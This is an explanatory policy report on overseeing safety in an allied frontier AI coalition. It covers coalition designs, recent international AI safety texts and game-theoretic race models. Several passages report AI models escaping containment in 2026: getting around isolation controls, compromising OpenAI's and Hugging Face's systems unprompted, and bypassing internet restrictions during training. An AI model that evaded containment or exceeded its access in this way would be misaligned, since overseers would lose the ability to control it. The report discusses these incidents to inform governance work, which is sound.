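# Safety and Alignment Oversight Inside an Allied Frontier AI Effort

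## What is a coalition frontier AI effort, and what would need oversight inside it?

In a coalition frontier AI effort, allied states and their AI developers coordinate or pool the development of the most advanced AI to stay ahead of rivals. In most proposals, the allies are democracies led by the United States, and the main rival is China. The strongest version would be a joint project, in which several states own one body that trains the models or pays companies to train them. No joint project exists as of December 2026. Companies train the most advanced models today, each under its own management and whatever law its home state applies.

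### Frontier models, training runs and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer produces such a model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The run adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP.

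In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would draw around 5 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is one reason for states to pool their money. The chip supply is another, since American firms design most advanced chips but depend on manufacturers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

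Size also gives governments something to regulate. Laws and proposals use a FLOP threshold as a stand-in for danger because the amount of computation is known before training. Governments would rather base rules on what a model can do, but developers often discover that only after training, or even after release. In 2024 Belfield took 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard, which only a few companies could reach, and only once or twice a year. The measure is crude because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Belfield grants that the scheme would make much less sense if such improvements, or new ways of spreading a run across many sites, broke the link between capability and large, visible data centres.

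Alignment concerns whether a model reliably pursues what its developers and overseers intend. Developers train a model and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with tendencies that nobody chose. The serious form of this problem is loss of control, in which a model acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it in time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of this risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Oversight is mostly about requiring developers to hold a model back in such cases.

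### Three forms a coalition could take

The tightest form is the joint project. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes one called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states, led by the United States, would own the project and hire one or more companies to build the models. Members could train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval. The United States would hold a majority of the founders' votes, but not enough to make the biggest decisions alone.

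A looser form is an allied public-private partnership. Belfield's version would pool money and chips from the US government, allied governments and Western companies to build very large computing clusters, probably on American soil. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, an American-led project in which allies share the costs and a private company is the lead contractor. Belfield expects Washington to decide after notifying and consulting the allies, who could object or withdraw.

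In the loosest form of coalition, each state keeps its own industry and the allies share supply chains and policy. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies trade chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on AI's most serious risks. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs.

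These forms would give overseers very different powers. MacAskill's project would put allied governments on the board of the body that commissions training, and give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in its data centres. Under Amodei's scheme, an ally worried about a training run in another member's territory could only raise it with that member's government.

The partnership is the hardest of the three to judge. Belfield argues that bringing in allies would make a project safer, because its managers would have to produce evidence and discuss it with outsiders, and a single leader could not easily make a very risky decision in secret. But the allies would have no vote, so they could restrain the project only by threatening to leave and take their chips, energy and talent with them. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence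 against China. A government in that position may stay even after reading an alarming risk assessment.

Governments have so far come closest to the loosest form of coalition. Examples include the US-led Pax Silica consortium, which has expanded (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*), and a call by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to President Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

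### Where oversight can act

Overseers can intervene before a model is trained, during training, when the developer starts using the model internally, and at release.

Before training, a government can ask for notice of a planned run, then for a risk assessment, and eventually for the right to approve or refuse the run. Belfield sketches that progression and compares it with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated next step, as the builders and operators of nuclear plants do. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a member that wants to train a model above the threshold outside the project must accept checks that the run will not produce a model that can meaningfully automate AI research. Refusing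 a run at this stage wastes little money, since nobody has paid for it yet. But the overseer has to rely on a forecast, because the model does not exist yet.

Once the run has begun, overseers can test intermediate versions of the model and monitor the hardware. Belfield describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, so the auditor can detect a possible hidden run without seeing the content of the computation. This check can't show whether a declared run is producing a dangerous model, so overseers also need evidence from inside the developer.

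OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it does not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon.

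Internal use is the stage outsiders most easily overlook. A new model may write code and run experiments for its developer well before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's actions.

At release, overseers have a finished model to examine and the best evidence they will get before the public uses it. Amodei's June essay focuses on this stage. Under its proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block deployment of a model that failed. Amodei compares this arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American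 regulator that certifies aircraft.

### Why danger can arise before release

A model in training or under test runs on computers connected to others, and it may be able to act through them. In this respect it differs from an airliner that has not yet passed its tests, which sits in a hangar where it can hurt few people.

A regulator whose powers began when a product went on sale would have had no say over two events at OpenAI in 2026. That summer, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In September, according to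 IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself over many steps, bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service.

Models can also do harm before release without misbehaving. Thieves could copy the weights, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Developers were therefore unlikely to keep out criminal syndicates or disloyal staff, let alone a hostile state. An unreleased model can also help build its successor, and if this happens fast enough, a developer could go through several generations of more powerful systems without selling any of them. In his November essay, Amodei calls for testing, and also for legislation that would place outside evaluators within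 developers and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The gap is wider for a coalition than for a single state because most of the frontier training and internal use would take place in the leading member. Product rules let each ally inspect only what enters its own market, so Canada or Japan could have an excellent law on AI products and still learn of a containment failure from press reports.

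### Pauses and halts

A pause is a temporary stop that a developer chooses for itself, while a halt is a stop that someone with authority over the developer imposes on it. News reports tend to blur the two, and the well-known cases of 2026 were all pauses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI suspended frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which developers run untrusted software). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. It paused again after the September incident. At the end of November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that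 Anthropic had also delayed training.

Even an automatic stop can be temporary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a new OpenAI rule under which a flagged process stops at once if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule is strict, but OpenAI wrote it and can relax it.

The difference between a pause and a halt matters because a developer that pauses decides when to start again while its competitors keep working. A halt takes that decision away from the developer, which is the party that delay sets back. A halt also requires more than a pause does: legal authority over the run, enough information to know when to use that authority, and a practical way to stop the chips.

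A joint project complicates this. If the governing board of MacAskill's project ordered its contractor to stop a run, that would be a halt for the contractor but only a pause for the coalition, because no higher authority could hold the coalition to it. Its members would also have to weigh stopping against losing ground to rivals, as companies do today, but with military power at stake as well as revenue.

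### Speed and delay

The coalition's purpose is to move faster than its rivals, but oversight sometimes requires delay. In the November essay, Amodei regards a general stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also thinks developers have to slow down to get through the coming period safely. He also concedes that being ahead gives his own company more influence over how others behave but accelerates the whole field.

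MacAskill's plan has the same difficulty. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place, to get decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worthwhile because a lead would give the project time to be careful at the crucial moments. Yet when he compares an international project with an American one, he lists more room to pause as an advantage of the international project, and falling behind competitors because of added bureaucracy as a drawback. Both follow from involving more governments. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, but if the nearest rival is only a few months behind, a pause of that length would use up the whole lead.

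## Do today's AI alliances bind their members to safety rules?

No group of allied states can yet order a developer to stop a training run or hold back a model. Governments and companies have signed or proposed several joint texts on AI since late 2025, some far more demanding than others. The main ones are Pax Silica, the Paris Call, Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, the Dumfries House Principles, and a statement by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission.

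Alliances of governments built for competitive strength generally impose few safety duties, because such duties slow their members down. Those that ask for safety generally don't include the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers and would bear most of the burden. Companies fit this pattern less well, since some have signed safety promises that the US government has not.

### Pax Silica

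The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the early members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Taiwan, Canada and the EU had guest status. Ten more countries signed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the same day.

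These members control much of what a frontier training run needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Such a coalition could attach safety conditions to the hardware, so that a developer who refused an inspection would get no more chips.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described it at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, as an economic security coalition, and planned working groups that would draw on each partner's expertise. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the goal as competing with China on supply chains. The Commission's announcement is about resilient silicon supplies and better coordination among trusted partners. A government could pursue all these aims without requiring any developer to test a model or report an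 accident.

In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration under Pax Silica. The declaration commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). It is unclear how much this would restrain a government that wanted mandatory testing, since people can disagree about what counts as strict. But a minister in one of those countries who proposed licences for large training runs would have to explain how the licences fitted with the declaration.

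### The 21-country statement

The leaders who signed the statement of 22 September 2026 asked for much more. They included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. One reason they gave, as Stanciuc reported, was that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

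The leaders wanted companies to test every frontier model before launch and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

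Such a body would come closest to an overseer of anything in the five texts, but it would be a forum for governments to talk, and the leaders only asked other states to consider creating it. Testing before launch would also have come too late to prevent OpenAI's two containment failures in 2026.

The statement binds nobody, and it lacks the signatures of the governments with the most control over frontier AI. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. The signatories were therefore asking for rules on companies that mostly operate under other governments.

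Some governments want both chips and safety, but seek them through separate groupings. The Netherlands, Singapore and Australia were already members of Pax Silica when their leaders signed the September statement, and the Commission had joined three months earlier. This separation wastes some of their bargaining power, because the hardware that gives them influence in Pax Silica does not help their safety requests in the other grouping.

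### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026 at the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The text was still open to endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

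The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but his government did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The best evidence against the simple guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, signed up to written safety duties without their government. Developers that sign commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This duty is more useful than anything in the September statement because it applies well before launch.

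However, the shutdown mechanism lets a developer pause but gives nobody else the power to impose a halt. The signatories did not agree on any result or incident that would oblige a company to use it, so a company could install an excellent system, never use it, and still keep its promise.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing practices and arrangements. Companies that already admit evaluators can therefore carry on as before, while any that prefer to keep them out can argue that the risk does not yet justify letting them in.

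The toughest commitment on paper is to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life. But "competent national authorities" set or recognise these standards and oversee compliance. The commitment is therefore only as strong as the law in a developer's home country, and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, did not sign.

Governments also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format, and to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. They committed to less on incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information but agreeing only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

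No one is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their commitments. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. Under either wording, no signatory gained a right to inspect another.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc's report notes that there are no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are fair. The Call still has some use, because an employee or a member of parliament can now cite OpenAI's signature when asking the company to show its shutdown mechanism for training runs.

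### Two British initiatives

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to go further through the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes his aim as a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

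No other government has signed this proposal so far. Burnham presented it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November as the start of a conversation. In a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham went slightly beyond the official wording and suggested that the experts might be embedded within the labs. Byrne asked whether the labs would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed, which is encouraging but falls well short of agreeing to an inspection.

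The G20 would bring in the missing states, but it would also make agreement harder because the two main rivals would have to accept the same text. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an honest broker. Timing is also a problem, because the summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after the proposal (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), and developers may train several generations of models before then.

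Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This fits badly with the Paris Call, whose signatories rely on national authorities to set or recognise the standards. If enough governments wait for an international deal, and that deal refers back to national standards, developers will have little to comply with.

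The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. The resulting ten principles were published on 4 December (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). They include the idea that humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences (The Straits Times, 2026, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*).

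Contributors to the Dumfries House Principles on AI included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. No other safety text discussed here has involved so many of the leading companies, and Google had stayed out of the Paris Call less than a month before. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are meant to help people judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system". George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed them by saying that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, that would be a stricter rule than anything OpenAI accepted in Paris, but his remark at the launch does not bind the company.

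### How the groupings compare

| Grouping | Purpose | Members with frontier developers | Safety duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Secure AI supply chains and compete with China | United States | None among its stated aims; its June AI declaration favours pro-growth policy over strict regulation | No safety enforcement |
| 21-country statement | Keep frontier AI under human control | No state that hosts a leading developer | Calls for mandatory testing before launch, outside assessment and incident sharing | None; suggests that UN members consider a new body |
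| Paris Call | Common evaluation, accountability and early warning | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed; the US government did not | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of risks, outside evaluation "where appropriate" | National authorities, under whatever standards they adopt |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | A G20 agreement on human control of AI | The G20 includes the United States and China; neither has agreed to it | Four proposed guardrails, including independent checks | Undecided |
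| Dumfries House Principles | Shared values for human-centred AI | Contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon; no member states | General principles, including prudence at the frontier | None |

The American government has joined the competitive grouping but signed none of the safety texts, which is consistent with the guess. But a missing signature is weak evidence about motives. The government may object to international commitments in general, or prefer to regulate at home. France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign the September text, yet all three had signed the Paris Call by 10 November. The Paris Call was weaker on testing, which may have made it easier for them to sign.

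The safety texts also seem to get vaguer as more of the leading developers take part. Leaders of countries with no leading developer called for mandatory tests. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside tests where appropriate, and the still wider group at Dumfries House produced principles with no regulatory force. Three texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the Dumfries House group never set out to regulate anyone, but this is what one would expect if companies mostly sign what places little burden on them.

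### Influence without a frontier lab

States can affect what happens without having a leading developer or owning a frontier model. Britain is the clearest example, though an unusual one, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has expertise that others want. In a letter to Burnham, it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham used the letter to make his case to Parliament, pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks, and offered the institute's help to other countries.

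The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), written by two of the forum's policy staff, backs a call for mid-sized economies to work together on frontier AI. It accompanied a paper co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The forum's piece warns that countries that can neither build advanced models nor get the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependence and weakness. Cooperation might give such countries models they could govern themselves. But it would also add another competitor in frontier AI, and the argument is mainly about sovereignty, so safety would still need its own rules.

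Hardware suppliers could exert more direct influence, but a single country that withheld equipment would risk a serious quarrel with Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power. The Netherlands, home to ASML, belongs to Pax Silica and signed both the September statement and the Paris Call. Yet Pax Silica's stated aims do not link the supply of ASML's machines to the safety testing that the Dutch government wants.

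## Does a lead over rivals make a coalition more careful?

The main safety argument for a coalition is that allies who pool their money, chips and researchers will get further ahead of their rivals, and that a developer well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. With a six-month lead, for example, it could spend four months testing a model and still finish first. This works only if the coalition widens the lead, its members prefer caution to more speed, and rivals don't speed up enough to cancel the gain.

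### The case for a lead

MacAskill wants a lead for this reason, and thinks that several countries together could build a larger lead than the United States would have alone. In his Forethought proposal, most of the benefit comes from combining a monopoly on developing AGI with limits on the leading country's power. The monopoly would allow more time during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve their successors very quickly, and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications.

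Anthropic suggests in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from copying American models through their outputs. In the paper's bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a race that close to push companies into releasing models without proper checks and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

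Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to hold back, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. But the claim that close races make developers careless has independent support from a model that three Oxford researchers published long before Anthropic existed.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

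A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability s, so the runner-up expects s(1 − e).
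- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is enough to win. It then expects about s − Δ.

Cutting safety pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. It has no reason to choose less, because winning by a wider margin earns it nothing. Its safety level is therefore

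s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the simplest form of the argument that a lead makes the leader more careful. In their result, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the maximum. Halving enmity has the same effect.

### What merging the front-runners does

In a simple example, three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The first two could be allied developers and the third their rival. If the allies merge, we assume the new team has a capability of 1.0, the same as the leader had alone.

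| Situation | Nearest competitor | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The first two merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| They merge, and the rival closes half the gap | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| They merge on paper but still race each other | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

These percentages illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. With enmity at 0.5, the merger would bring the leader to total safety.

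The whole benefit comes from removing the closest competitor. If the leader merged with the team at 0.5 instead, its safety would stay at 0.1. This is a problem for a coalition of states, because the closest competitors of a leading American developer are mostly other American developers. Bringing Canada or Japan into a project would add money, talent and perhaps inspectors, but the closest competitor would remain. MacAskill's limit on training outside the project would help, because it would bind the American companies too.

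A full merger may not be necessary. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the same algebra works if enmity varies. Suppose enmity is only 0.2 between the two allies but stays at 1 between them and the rival. The runner-up then has no reason to overtake until the leader's safety passes 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, the same level that a merger would allow. Allies who trust each other enough could therefore get the benefit while keeping separate industries. The last row of the table shows what happens if they sign a treaty but keep competing as before.

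The example is also a favourable case. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, with enmity at 1, the average risk of disaster is 75% with three teams and 67% with two. This improvement is much smaller than in the example because removing a team does not always remove the runner-up.

The authors acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities and safety levels, as well as teams reacting to each other over time. Each team chooses once, so a leader can't pause, see what the rival does and start again. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of their controls during testing and training in 2026. The model also doesn't allow anyone to steal a model's weights or attack a data centre. Most importantly here, a merger doesn't change the rival's capability or enmity in the model, so we have to add the third row of the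 table ourselves.

### What later models change

Luck weakens the link between a lead and victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a parameter called decisiveness to set how reliably a higher score wins. At maximum decisiveness, the formula for the leader's safety is again Δ/e. When luck matters more, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by less, and states generally take more care.

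Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify a surprising 2013 finding that teams can become more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. They find open knowledge more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. States that can see each other's progress may relax if they discover they are far apart, or race harder if they discover they are close. A coalition with a wide lead might therefore do better to let its rival see that lead.

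In a version of the model where the loser's tests carry risk as well as the winner's, each side has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. The level of safety they choose can fall by half if neither side knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the danger.

A wider lead can even make things worse. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A wider lead therefore helps least when a coalition says it exists to beat China.

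*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they greatly fear losing control. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. In that case the lead makes the front-runner careful, as MacAskill hopes, but its pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

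In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single choice with a race over time. Two firms advance their technology, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced one has gone. Each can stop for good at any moment. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends between the point where a monopolist would stop and a somewhat later limit. In several versions of the model these two points are close, so rivals who can watch each other go little further than a monopolist would. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. They always do if each strongly suspects the other will never stop.

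This suggests that reliable monitoring could achieve much of what MacAskill wants from a monopoly. The inference is tentative because the model has no coalition, only two firms that start level. But monitoring would work whether the lead was two months or two years.

### Whether a coalition would spend its lead on caution

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" parts of that lead for alignment work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed the government would care about safety. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

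In Armstrong's model, the leading developer uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. Real developers and governments do gain from a larger margin, in revenue and military strength. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, for example, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. The United States has used it to sell AI abroad, strengthen its cyber defences and gain leverage over Beijing. Anthropic says the lead gives democracies time to set rules, but the lead would be shrinking if developers were using it to go slowly.

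Amodei has since been more explicit about slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their companies' lead over Chinese projects. This treats the lead as time available for delay, as the safety argument requires. But it limits how much a coalition can slow down without setting a minimum, so a government could follow the rule without slowing down at all.

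More efficient safety methods might also help less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which developers trade safety against performance. After a breakthrough in alignment, they can build the same systems more safely, or build more powerful and riskier ones to beat their competitors. Competition can cancel the entire benefit. So even if a coalition used its lead to do good alignment research, its members might use the results to develop AI faster.

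One reply is that democracies are more careful than their rivals, so strengthening them makes the race safer even if they don't slow down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor does not reliably raise safety unless that competitor is much more safety-conscious than the others. Anthropic offers evidence that the difference is large. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. However, the DeepSeek test measures resistance to misuse and is weak evidence about loss of control, where OpenAI's record in 2026 was poor.

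A government deciding how long to pause would also need to know the coalition's lead in months, and nobody can supply a reliable figure. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more but called such estimates uncertain. Bauschard asks what the lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while another was ahead in robotics or in putting AI to use. A country could also lose first place with the next release.

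Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction is harmful. Suppose the merged team in the example believes that its rival is still at 0.5 when it has actually reached 0.75. The team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.25, and the chance of disaster is about 75%. If the team instead thinks a distant rival is close, it takes unnecessary risks.

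The United States has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Washington rushed to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. I expect officials in an AI coalition would make the same mistake, since they would be blamed for losing the race.

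### How a rival might respond

Building a lead may provoke the rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions behind a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American-led project as a threat to its survival. It could erase the lead by stealing the project's research. If it could not, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project finished.

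They consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size needs huge data centres, a great deal of power and many staff, which are hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Any lead that leaves enough time for caution therefore also risks an attack.

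Two further dangers follow from the same assumptions. AI could overwhelm a nuclear power only if it improved extremely fast, and developers would find it hardest to control at that speed. The few people who controlled such a system would also gain enormous power at home, which undermines the idea that the project protects democracy.

The weak point is the threat of attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. MacAskill suggests that other countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to stop the United States from building AGI alone. China would have at least as much reason to threaten a coalition that excluded it.

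A milder response would be for China to race harder. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing the contest that way. There is some evidence that it is already racing. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, but one company's plan does not show that the government has decided to race.

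Anthropic replies that China lacks the chips to speed up much. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also notes that Beijing was investing heavily in chips before the export controls began. But Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and copying American models. If a coalition left those routes open, its rival could keep narrowing the lead the coalition had worked to build.

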